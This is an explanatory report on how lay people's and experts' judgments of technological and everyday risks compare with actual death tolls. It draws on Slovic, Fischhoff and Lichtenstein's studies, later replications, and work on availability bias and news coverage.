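# Lay judgments of technological risk compared with the actual hazards

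## What it means for a risk judgment to match a hazard

Much research on risk perception compares how dangerous people think things are with the harm those things do. In a study reported in *Rating the Risks* (1979), the American psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had several groups rank 30 activities and technologies by riskiness, including vaccinations, power mowers and handguns. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth.

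The gap may exist because the specialists had the facts and the League members did not. But two groups who know the same facts could also differ because they mean different things by "risky". Another possible reason is that the specialists' figures for nuclear accidents were calculations that nobody had been able to check against experience. Telling these explanations apart takes a few definitions.

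A hazard is an activity, substance or technology that can cause harm. Fischhoff notes in *Risk*, his 1989 guide for the US National Research Council, that most hazards are also useful. Formal definitions of risk usually combine the probability of a harm with its size, and Bostrom lists three approaches in *Risk Perceptions* (1997). An analyst can look only at how bad the worst outcome would be. She can also multiply each outcome by its probability and add the products to get the expected loss, or weigh several features of the whole probability distribution, such as its average and spread. Two analysts who agree on every number can therefore disagree about which hazard is riskier.

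Perceived risk is the rating or rank people give a hazard when asked how risky it is. In the 1979 study, respondents gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Their answer may reflect a belief about deaths, a feeling, a moral objection or a mixture of these.

Lay people are those with no professional training in the hazard they are judging. Experts are those whose profession is to study, assess or manage that hazard. These definitions leave open whether experts judge it more accurately. Both terms depend on the hazard, so a toxicologist is a lay person when judging dams.

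### Yardsticks

Checking whether a risk judgment matches a hazard requires a measure of the hazard. The simplest is the number of deaths it causes in an average year, called the fatality estimate below. This measure makes rare activities look safe even when they are dangerous for the people who do them. If only fifty people in a country practised a sport and five of them died each year, the sport would rank far below household falls.

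Dividing deaths by the number of people exposed corrects for differences in how many people face each hazard, but somebody has to decide who counts as exposed. Around 1980, about 1,500 Americans a year died in pleasure-boating accidents, or six per million people, according to the risk tables in *Appendix B Tables List*. Most Americans never went boating. If one in ten did, the rate among boaters was sixty per million, which moves boating far up the list of risks even though the number of deaths is the same.

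Deaths per unit of output measure how many people die to produce something a society has decided to have. Fischhoff uses the example of coal mining. Over about three decades in the middle of the twentieth century, accidental deaths per ton of American coal fell a great deal, while deaths per employee rose slightly. Both figures are right, because each miner was digging much more coal. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal will look at deaths per ton and a union leader at deaths per employee, so they will disagree about whether mining has become safer.

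Years of life lost, another common measure, gives more weight to deaths among the young. Suppose one hazard kills ten people a year aged about 20, each with 60 years left to live, and another kills fifty people a year aged about 75, each with 10 years left. The second hazard causes five times as many deaths, but the first causes more years of life lost, 600 against 500. Some analysts count lost working days, which includes injuries and leaves out retired people.

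All of these measures are averages, so they can be the same for a hazard that kills people steadily and one that kills many in a rare catastrophe. Another measure, disaster potential, is the number of people a hazard could kill in its worst plausible event.

The choice of how to measure risk can affect which hazards get priority. In 1987 experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, near the top of 31 environmental problems. Opinion polls from about the same time put chemical waste and water pollution at the top and indoor air much lower. Bostrom points out that if the agency set its spending only by the size of a risk and the scope for reducing it, it might have to spend as much on radon as on cleaning up toxic waste sites. In *Defining Risk*, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope (1984) call defining risk a political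 act because a definition expresses the values of whoever writes it.

### Counted deaths and modelled deaths

Fatality estimates may be counts of actual deaths, as for commercial aviation or handguns, or the output of a model, as for a nuclear power station. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein looked for the best technical estimate of yearly deaths for each of their 30 hazards and found one for 25. Some of these were counts of known victims. Others, including the figures for nuclear and fossil-fuel power, were inferences about processes that scientists only partly understood. They found no estimate for food colouring.

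Tobacco and alcohol fall in between. Both cause many deaths, but researchers have to compare large groups of people over time to work out how many.

A new technology has caused too few deaths, if any, for analysts to estimate its risk by counting them, so they use something like a fault tree. They start from the bad outcome, say radioactive waste escaping from a sealed underground store, and work backwards to the events that could cause it, such as a volcano, a meteorite, groundwater or somebody drilling in the wrong place. They then estimate the probability of each event and combine the estimates. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, stress how much judgment goes into this. Someone has to decide what belongs on the tree and how much each branch matters, and any event that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total. For a new dam, analysts can draw on the record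 of other dams, about one in 300 of which fails when its reservoir first fills, but a really new technology has no comparable record.

Even a modelled estimate of a hazard can arrive long after the technology is in use. Commercial reactors had been running for well over a decade by October 1975. Until then, there was no method for quantifying the safety of the common type of American reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history of how the agency tried to decide how safe reactors needed to be.

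In a comparison of lay people with experts, counted deaths are a better test of an expert's ranking than modelled deaths, because they record what happened. Modelled deaths are other experts' estimates, which may be right, but agreement with them is weak evidence that the ranking is accurate.

### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

Suppose hazard A kills ten people every year, one at a time. Hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people at once, and otherwise kills no one. B's expected deaths are 100,000 divided by 10,000, or ten a year, so the two hazards are equal by the most common measure, expected annual deaths.

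Another scoring rule raises the death toll N of each fatal event to the power 1.2, so that large accidents count for somewhat more per death. A single death still scores 1, so A gets ten points a year. For B, 100,000 deaths score 100,000^1.2, or one million points, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that gives an expected score of 100.

| Measure, per year | Hazard A | Hazard B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
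| Most deaths in one event | 1 | 100,000 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Expected score with N to the power 1.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0 | 99.99% |

Someone who ranks B far above A may have made no factual error. She may know both death tolls and both probabilities and care more about a catastrophe than about the same number of deaths spread out.

The committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety included the exponent of 1.2 in a trial proposal in 1980, to give companies a reason to reduce the worst accidents. It applied the exponent only to early deaths, which follow soon after an accident, and counted cancer deaths many years later one for one. It also suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early one. So professional risk assessors, too, explicitly weighted some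 deaths more heavily than others.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent. At 1.1, B scores about 32. At 1.5 it scores about 3,200. Nobody can read the correct value off the world, and some people would say that it is exactly 1, because a death is a death however many others occur that day. Against them one can say that the loss of 100,000 people in one place takes hospitals, firms and whole families with it, harms that a count of bodies leaves out. (The committee discussed the loss of farmland or an aquifer too, and proposed no goal for it.)

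In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected the whole family of formulas, partly because an accident is also a signal about the future. People may learn nothing from a crash that kills many for a familiar reason, while a small failure in a poorly understood technology can suggest that much worse accidents are coming. If that is right, no function of N alone will capture how much an accident matters.

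Ranking B higher is defensible, however, only if the person has the numbers roughly right. If she ranks it higher because she thinks its yearly chance is 1 in 100, she is making a factual error that her values can't justify. An observer can't tell from the ranking alone whether she has made such an error, so researchers have to ask people separately how many deaths a hazard causes in a normal year and how many it would cause in a disastrous one. *Rating the Risks* asked for both estimates.

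### Four senses of tracking

"Do lay judgments track the hazards?" runs together several questions with different tests.

Getting the order right means putting the deadlier hazard above the less deadly one. The usual measure is a rank correlation. Give each of n hazards a rank in both lists, take the difference d between its two ranks, and, provided there are no ties, compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

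Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five hazards have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a person moves the fourth to the top and leaves the others in sequence. The person's ranks are 2, 3, 4, 1 and 5, the squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 9 and 0, and ρ is 1 − 72/120, or 0.4. A single hazard has much less effect in a list of 30, where the gap between first and twentieth place for nuclear power lowers the correlation between the two lists by only about 0.08. Two groups can therefore agree closely overall and still disagree sharply about the most disputed technology.

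A person can rank hazards correctly but badly misjudge their size. Someone who believes that the rarest cause of death on a list kills 5 people a year and the most common kills 50, when the true figures are 5 and 50,000, may still have a perfect rank correlation of 1. Size matters for deciding how much to spend, and the measure of error in size is how many times too high or too low each estimate is.

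A risk judgment that matches a hazard should also track changes in it. Concern should fall if the hazard becomes half as deadly and stay the same if the hazard does. Slovic and colleagues report that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade, but the long-run danger of living near a fault does not follow that pattern. A survey taken at a single time cannot detect this kind of failure because it cannot distinguish an outdated judgment from a current one.

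Finally, a lay judgment might match a hazard by correctly warning about something new before there are deaths to compare it with. This sense is the hardest to test and probably the most important for policy. In the 1970s, biologists raised the remote possibility that recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, could create dangerous organisms. Public debate soon went well beyond the evidence, and the scientists regretted having spoken. One episode proves little, so a fair test would need many cases, including hazards that alarmed people but came to nothing and hazards that killed people while hardly anyone worried.

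Risk judgments that match hazards in one sense may not match them in another. In particular, knowing well what kills people today is weak evidence that someone can predict what will kill people in thirty years.

### From accident statistics to questionnaires

The comparison of technical risk with public attitudes took its modern form in 1969, when Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a paper in *Science* on how much risk society accepts in return for the benefits of a technology. Starr used national accident records instead of surveying people. He assumed that these records reveal what people will tolerate, and that these preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences.

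Starr plotted risk against benefit and suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of sport, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as those of electric power. He also suggested that the acceptable level of risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, and that people seem to use the ordinary death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for how much other risk they will accept.

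Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce Starr's results from the same data and could not. The line for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit to plot, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. With it removed, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit on the involuntary line, compared with a power of 1.8 on the voluntary one. The two lines then crossed, so no constant factor of 1,000 separated them. Starr also put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a person, but another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen did accept that personal control matters to people, and they noted that Starr had hedged his results more carefully than many who cited him.

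Better accident records would still show only the risks people lived with, not what they believed about those risks at the time or whether they had any choice. Fischhoff objects that the method treats whatever exists as right, so a society that has undervalued its miners' lives will go on doing so with statistical backing.

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a 1978 questionnaire study by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, put Starr's question about risks and benefits directly to ordinary people. Unlike accident records, questionnaires let people object to the risks they live with. But people will also answer questions they have never thought about, and Fischhoff warns that such answers may shift easily.

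## Experiments on how well people know what kills

Some questions about hazards, such as whether strokes or accidents kill more Americans, can be answered from death records without any value judgment. In 1974 and 1975, psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, asked two groups of lay people questions like this. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports the results and four further experiments.

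Their list had 41 causes of death, with the number of deaths per year taken from national statistics. Botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, was near the bottom with about two American deaths a year, and heart disease was near the top with about 738,000. The researchers made 106 pairs from the list. In one of the closest pairs, fireworks killed 1.25 times as many people as measles, and in the most unequal pairs the ratio was around 100,000. Participants imagined picking an American at random, chose which of the two causes was more likely to kill that person in the next year, and wrote down how many times more likely it was.

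The 111 students picked the more common cause of death in a pair 71.3% of the time. The 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in town, did so 76.8% of the time. Guessing at random would give 50%. Both groups were generally right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, and often wrong when the difference was smaller. Some pairs misled them even when the difference was much larger. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but only 37% of the students and 45% of the League members chose lightning.

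So people had the order roughly right. They did much worse on size. The median student's ratios were off by a factor of 22.5 on average, and the median League member's by 17.6. Nearly everyone knew that motor vehicle accidents killed more people than diabetes, for example, but the true ratio was 1.4 and the students' average answer was 356. (The average here is a geometric mean, which keeps a few enormous answers from swamping the rest.)

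These errors were consistent. Someone who ranked accidents above stroke and stroke above emphysema almost always ranked accidents above emphysema, and the average answers of the two groups correlated at 0.93. People seemed to have a fairly stable ranking of causes of death, which was wrong in places.

### Two kinds of error

Lichtenstein and colleagues separated the students' errors into a primary and a secondary bias, and the comparison of stroke with botulism shows both. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism. On the line they fitted to the students' answers for all the pairs, that true ratio corresponds to a judged ratio of about 1,000. This tendency to underestimate large ratios is the primary bias. The students' actual answer for stroke and botulism was only 106, about a ninth of what the line predicts. This additional error, specific to the pair, is the secondary bias.

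The two errors together led the students to see little difference between the death tolls of asthma and botulism. Asthma killed 920 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 1.5 times as many, and only 59% of them chose asthma as the more common cause of death.

Stroke and accidents are a purer case of secondary bias. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. Flattening can shrink a ratio towards 1 but can't reverse it, so something about these two causes must have misled people.

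In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause directly, because a ratio doesn't show which of the two causes in a pair a person has misjudged. To give the students a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were about right.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate, given 50,000 vehicle deaths | Average estimate, given 1,000 electrocutions |
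| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Excess cold | 334 | 468 | 211 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The primary bias takes a more familiar form in these estimates, which are too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. The secondary bias is how far the estimate for each cause lies from the general curve. Stroke and accidents are both common causes of death, but the students' estimate was nearly right for accidents and about a twentieth of the actual number or less for stroke.

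The students who had heard the larger starting figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because they started from that figure and adjusted too little, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. One group overestimated deaths from cold and the other underestimated them. A statement such as "people think floods kill 800 Americans a year" therefore depends partly on how the researcher asked. The secondary bias was less affected by the starting figure. The two groups' estimates deviated from their own curves in similar ways for the same causes, with a correlation of 0.91.

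### Deaths that come to mind

Lichtenstein and colleagues explained much of this with the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed in 1973. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, since common things are easier to remember than rare ones. But a murder is easier to remember than a death from diabetes, and newspapers report murders more often.

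The researchers went through the Eugene daily paper for alternate months of 1975, 184 days in all. The paper reported 715 accidental deaths and 12 deaths from stroke. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. The number of deaths reported for each cause helped predict which causes the students overestimated.

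News coverage doesn't explain all the errors. The Eugene newspaper reported one death from asthma and none from botulism. People may also confuse the chance that a death is due to asthma with the chance that someone with asthma dies of it. On a scale from 0 to 20, students rated the chance that someone with the disease dies of it at 10.3 for botulism and 2.1 for asthma. That fits how people judged this pair, but across the whole list these ratings had almost no correlation with the errors in the direct estimates.

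Barbara Combs and Slovic then did a similar count for two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. According to Slovic and colleagues, diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported.

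Some of that correlation could arise because both numbers rise with the real number of deaths. To check, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which compare the two numbers after removing whatever each shares with the true death toll. These were higher, at 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. An increase is possible because the papers' coverage had little to do with actual deaths. Where people's estimates differed from the records, they erred in the same direction as the news coverage.

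This still doesn't prove that newspapers cause the errors because, as Slovic and colleagues point out, editors may print what their readers already think important. Explaining the errors to people did little to correct them. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students about memorable and heavily publicised deaths and asked them to allow for this, but these students did no better than 22 who received no warning. In a second experiment, they asked students to improve on earlier wrong answers. The students who also read an explanation of the errors got closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not.

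People were also overconfident in their answers, and experts may be too. When lay people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the deadlier of two causes, they were right 73% of the time. In the same experiment, 30% of them gave odds of more than 50 to 1 on the false statement that homicides outnumber suicides.

News coverage looks much the same half a century later. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from the 15 causes compared and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of it. The three outlets differed little, and Acisu (2025), in a note on the method, reports a similar pattern across more than 200 American news sources.

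The *New York Times* covered terrorism over 18,000 times as much as its share of deaths would suggest. This figure calls for caution because the analysts counted articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts but only the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States. The general pattern doesn't depend on that figure. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, report that Calvin Isch, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, searched 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020 and found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

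News coverage also follows changes in hazards poorly. According to Our World in Data, changes in death rates account for only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. In 23 of 27 Gallup polls since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over the period. People who often follow local crime news are more than three times as likely to be extremely concerned about crime as those who rarely or never do. The news may make them more concerned, but worried people may also seek out crime news.

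### Is the flattening a bias at all?

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the experiment with German students and German death statistics. The 45 students who judged the original 106 pairs were right 71.2% of the time, almost exactly the same score as the students in Oregon. But the researchers doubt that the primary bias is a fault in how people think about death.

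Their argument rests on regression toward the mean, which appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. If true death tolls and people's estimates are put on scales with the same average and spread, and the correlation between them is ρ, then a cause x standard deviations from the average has an expected estimate ρx standard deviations from it. With a correlation of 0.9, a cause two standard deviations above average has an expected estimate only 1.8 above, and a cause two below has one only 1.8 below. People therefore tend to underestimate common causes and overestimate rare ones, which is the primary bias.

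The same arithmetic works in the other direction. For a cause with an estimate of y, the expected true value is ρy. So the causes that people think are very common have true tolls that are, on average, less extreme than the estimates, and people appear to overestimate common causes. When Hertwig and colleagues sorted their German data by actual deaths, they found the primary bias, and when they sorted the same data by estimated deaths, they found the reverse. It's hard to regard a bias as a distortion in people's heads if its direction depends on how the analyst sorts the data.

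This seems right, but noise may not account for all of the flattening, because the two curves were not perfect mirror images. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid writing down very large numbers. Lichtenstein and colleagues had rejected that explanation because students judging how often words appear in print showed no flattening, even when one word was thousands of times as common as the other.

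The argument also doesn't change the size of the errors. Someone who thinks heart disease kills 26,000 Americans a year when it kills 738,000 will misjudge how much to spend on it, whether the cause is bias or noise.

Noise explains the secondary bias much less well. Random errors should differ from person to person, but the Oregon students and the League members made the same mistakes about the same pairs, with a correlation of 0.90. Hertwig and colleagues could predict how many people would get each pair wrong from the average and spread of people's numerical estimates, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual errors. But those averages already include any mistake that people share.

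### Knowing the risks of one's own age

Another reply is that the researchers asked about the wrong population. The national number of strokes is of little use to a 20-year-old. Accidents kill far more people of that age than stroke does, so the students' worst mistake would have been correct for their own age group. Researchers began to allow for this in the 1990s, and Hakes and Viscusi (2003), in *Dead Reckoning*, list two additions to the original analysis, the death rate in each age group and the life expectancy lost to each cause.

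The economists Daniel Benjamin and William Dougan reanalysed the 1978 data in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death* (1997). Taking age into account, they could not reject the hypothesis that people's estimates are unbiased. They argue that because learning about risks takes time and effort, people learn about the ones that matter to them and stay vague about the rest. In their view, this would also explain why workers seem to judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly well.

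They and a colleague later tested the idea by asking students to estimate deaths first for the whole country and then for their own age group. The second set of estimates was almost unbiased. Armantier (2006), in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, suspected that the order of the questions had caused this. He recruited six groups of 35 students. Three of the groups each completed only one survey, about either the whole population, their own age group, or people aged 40 to 44. All three groups showed the usual pattern, overestimating deaths from rare causes and underestimating deaths from common ones.

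The results were clearer for the groups that filled in two surveys. When students had just estimated deaths for the whole country, their estimates for their own age group looked nearly unbiased, but so did their estimates for people aged 40 to 44, about whom they had no special knowledge. The first survey had apparently given them numbers that they then adjusted downward.

Armantier did find some support for Benjamin and Dougan. Students asked only about their own age group ranked causes of death more accurately than the others did, and agreed more with one another. So people may well rank the risks they face more accurately than national risks, without knowing the size of either. A later study in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, summarised in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Death Risk Biases*, compared people's beliefs about their own risk with the actual risk for their age and sex.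 It too found a bias, with low-risk groups overestimating their chance of dying on the road and high-risk groups underestimating it.

### Which memories people use

For more than 25 years, researchers mostly used availability to explain results after the fact. Hertwig and colleagues derived testable predictions from it and compared these with rival accounts of how people judge which of two causes kills more people.

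In one version of availability, people compare two causes of death, such as heart attacks and breast cancer, by recalling the family, friends and acquaintances who died of each and picking the cause with more deaths. In the other, they go by how easily a cause comes to mind, which the researchers measured by how often German newspapers mentioned deaths from it and, in a second study, by how quickly people recognised its name. A third account is that people pick up real frequencies from experience without trying, but remember them as closer to the average than they are. A fourth is that people know only how broad categories compare, for instance that diseases kill more people than natural disasters.

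Two explanations of how people judge the frequency of risks did about equally well. One is that people count cases among those they know, and the other is that they have a blurred memory of the real frequencies. Across 736 comparisons, including separate sets of cancers and infectious diseases, the predictions of these two explanations were off by about 20 percentage points, compared with 27 for an explanation based on ease of recall and 29 for one based on broad categories. Offering money for accurate answers made no difference.

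Newspapers thus matter less in this account than the American studies suggested. Deaths among people's own acquaintances are also a better sample than deaths in the news. A heart attack in the family is as memorable as a plane crash and far more likely. For the original list of causes, the number of deaths that people could recall among their acquaintances correlated at 0.87 with the true toll, while the number of newspaper mentions correlated at 0.43.

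The two winning accounts make different predictions for the 199 of 736 comparisons in which the majority picked the rarer cause. Blurred memory cannot predict these errors, because blurring brings two frequencies closer together without changing their order. Counting acquaintances correctly predicted 162 of them, but it also predicted a wrong majority in 74 comparisons that most people got right. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that people probably switch between methods, which seems the most sensible reading.

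The German students' estimates of mortality were off by a factor of about three on average, roughly the same error people made when estimating the populations of countries in an earlier study. Lay people may be no worse at estimating deaths than at estimating populations.

### Recorded deaths and new technologies

These experiments test knowledge of recorded deaths, so their list includes only familiar causes. Most of the 41 causes are diseases or natural events, and the few technologies among them, such as cars, firearms, fireworks and smallpox vaccination, had existed for generations.

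Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people would make the same errors, perhaps larger ones, when judging hazards without good statistics, such as recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste. They had no data on this, and later work makes it hard to say what to expect. When Hertwig and colleagues tested individual choices about cancers and infections, counting acquaintances who had had each disease gave an answer in only 24% of the comparisons, because many people could not think of anyone who had had either. Counting would never give an answer for a technology that has not yet killed anybody, and there would be no true frequency to remember. People would have to rely on the news, their imagination, older technologies that seem similar, or their trust in whoever is in charge.

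## How lay and expert rankings of technologies compare with deaths

The 30 hazards in *Rating the Risks* included nuclear power, pesticides and X-rays, none of which were among the 41 causes of death, as well as sports such as skiing and jobs such as fire fighting. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave the list to 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of the Active Club, a service club of business and professional people, and 15 people who worked in risk assessment.

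All of them judged the "present risk of death" from each item, on the scale that gives the least risky item a 10, and went back over their numbers until they believed them. The instructions settled some borderline cases, so the deaths from motor vehicles included cyclists and pedestrians hit by cars. These are the ranks for twelve of the 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | Experts | League | Students | Active Club |
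| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Spray cans | 26 | 14 | 13 | 23 |
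| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

All the groups ranked motor vehicles, handguns, smoking and motorcycles near the top, and vaccinations, home appliances and power mowers in the bottom third.

### Where the League and the experts disagreed

Over all 30 hazards, the squared differences between the League's ranks and the experts' ranks add up to 1,828. Spearman's formula then gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,828) / (30 × 899) ≈ 0.59

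The correlation between the two lists is moderate. Nuclear power, whose ranks differ by 19 places, contributes 361 to the sum of squared rank differences, about a fifth of the total of 1,828. Without it, and with the other 29 hazards re-ranked, the sum falls to 1,390 and the correlation rises to about 0.66. So the most famous disagreement in this literature accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two lists.

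X-rays, mountain climbing and spray cans come next, with gaps of 15, 14 and 12 places. Together with nuclear power they account for just over half of the total. Without any of the four, the correlation for the other 26 hazards is about 0.79. (Removing the largest disagreements will always raise a correlation, so this shows that the dispute is concentrated in a few items. It doesn't show that 0.79 is the "real" level of agreement.)

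The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth, much closer to the experts than the League or the students did, yet its overall ranking was the furthest from the experts'. Views on nuclear power alone therefore do not explain how far each lay group differed from the experts. The correlation with the experts' ranking was about 0.64 for the students, 0.59 for the League and 0.54 for the Active Club. The lay groups' rankings were closer to each other, with the League's correlating at about 0.82 with the students' and 0.92 with the Active Club's.

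Much of the remaining disagreement involves two groups of activities and technologies. The League ranked private flying, police work, fire fighting, hunting, mountain climbing and skiing 5 to 14 places higher than the experts did. These are dangerous mainly to the few people who take part. The experts gave much higher ranks to X-rays, food preservatives, electric power, swimming and contraceptives, which expose many millions of people to a small danger each. The first group accounts for 29% of the squared differences in rank between the League and the experts, and the second for 32%. The first group also accounts for 43% of the squared differences between the Active Club and the experts.

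One explanation is that lay people were thinking of the danger to a participant and the experts of the danger to the country. The wording of the task left some room for this. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with instructions as close to the original as possible. They asked people to "consider the risk of dying as a consequence of this activity or technology", which does not specify whose risk. They also told people to include the miners who die producing coal for power stations, so they probably intended to count everyone. But someone asked about the risk of dying from mountain climbing may well think of the risk to a climber.

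X-rays are harder to explain this way, because the individual patient's risk is small too. Slovic and colleagues observe that diagnostic X-rays also expose people to radiation and carry risks similar to those of nuclear power, but hardly anyone dreads them, and people often underestimate the harm. They suggest that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons may explain the difference. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that the pattern has lasted. Surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find that the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and medical X-rays and radon as much lower ones, while most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste lower than the public does and X-rays and radon higher.

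### Ratings against death tolls

So far this report has used the experts' ranking as the standard, which assumes that the experts were right. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also compared every group's judgments with technical fatality estimates, which they had for 25 of the 30 hazards.

| Group | People | Rank correlation with experts (30 hazards) | Correlation of risk ratings with technical fatality estimates (25 hazards) |
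| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 15 | | 0.92 |
| League | 40 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Students | 30 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by its straight-line relation with another. By that measure, death tolls explain about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, 38% in the League's, 31% in the Active Club's and 25% in the students'. Lay people's ratings also tended to rise with death tolls, but only loosely. The researchers concluded that the experts seemed to treat "risk" and "yearly deaths" as the same thing.

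The experts' correlation of 0.92 with the death figures partly reflects experts agreeing with other experts, because some of those figures, including the ones for nuclear power and fossil fuels, were modelled. Fifteen people with varied backgrounds are also a small group to represent experts in general. Still, most of the deadliest hazards on the list, such as cars and handguns, had good death counts, and the correlation would have been lower if the experts had badly misjudged those.

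Some of the disagreements also can't be checked against deaths, because the researchers had no technical estimate for pesticides, spray cans, food preservatives, food colouring or prescription antibiotics. The League ranked spray cans 12 places higher than the experts did and food preservatives 11 places lower, but there was no death toll to show which group was more accurate.

### Did lay people simply have the wrong numbers?

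If lay people meant yearly deaths when they talked about risk, and were only misinformed about the numbers, then their risk ratings should fit their own estimates of deaths very well, however wrong those estimates were. The researchers tested this by asking League members and students how many Americans die from each hazard in an average year. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, an American government teaching page, reprints the answers, which are geometric means, beside the technical estimates. Here are eight of the eleven hazards with the highest technical estimates:

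| Hazard | Technical estimate | League estimate | Student estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 2,400 |
| Alcoholic beverages | 100,000 | 12,000 | 2,600 |
| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 10,500 |
| Handguns | 17,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Electric power | 14,000 | 660 | 500 |
| Swimming | 3,000 | 930 | 370 |
| X-rays | 2,300 | 90 | 40 |
| Private aviation | 1,300 | 550 | 650 |

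Both groups underestimated all eleven death tolls. The League's estimates were too low by a factor of 26 for X-rays, 22 for smoking and 21 for electric power, but by less than 2 for motor vehicles. This pattern resembles the flattening in the earlier experiments, where people also underestimated common causes of death. The electric power estimate may also reflect a misunderstanding, since people probably think of electric shocks, which killed about 1,000 Americans a year at the time, and not of the deaths from mining and power-station smoke that a technical estimate may include.

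The size of such estimates depends heavily on how the question is asked. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people asked directly for the death rate from influenza put it at 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. When the researchers told people that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, the average answer was 4,800, or 6 deaths per 100,000 cases. The order in which people's estimates rank the hazards is more reliable. Over the eleven deadliest hazards, the League's estimates have a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the technical estimates, and the students' about 0.77.

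But the risk ratings did not follow people's own estimates as they should have if risk just meant deaths. Over the whole list, *Rating the Risks* reports, lay ratings were no more closely related to lay fatality estimates than to the technical ones. Nuclear power is the most striking case. League members and students gave it the lowest death toll of all 30 hazards in an average year and also the highest risk rating. (Their estimates for a disastrous year were very different.)

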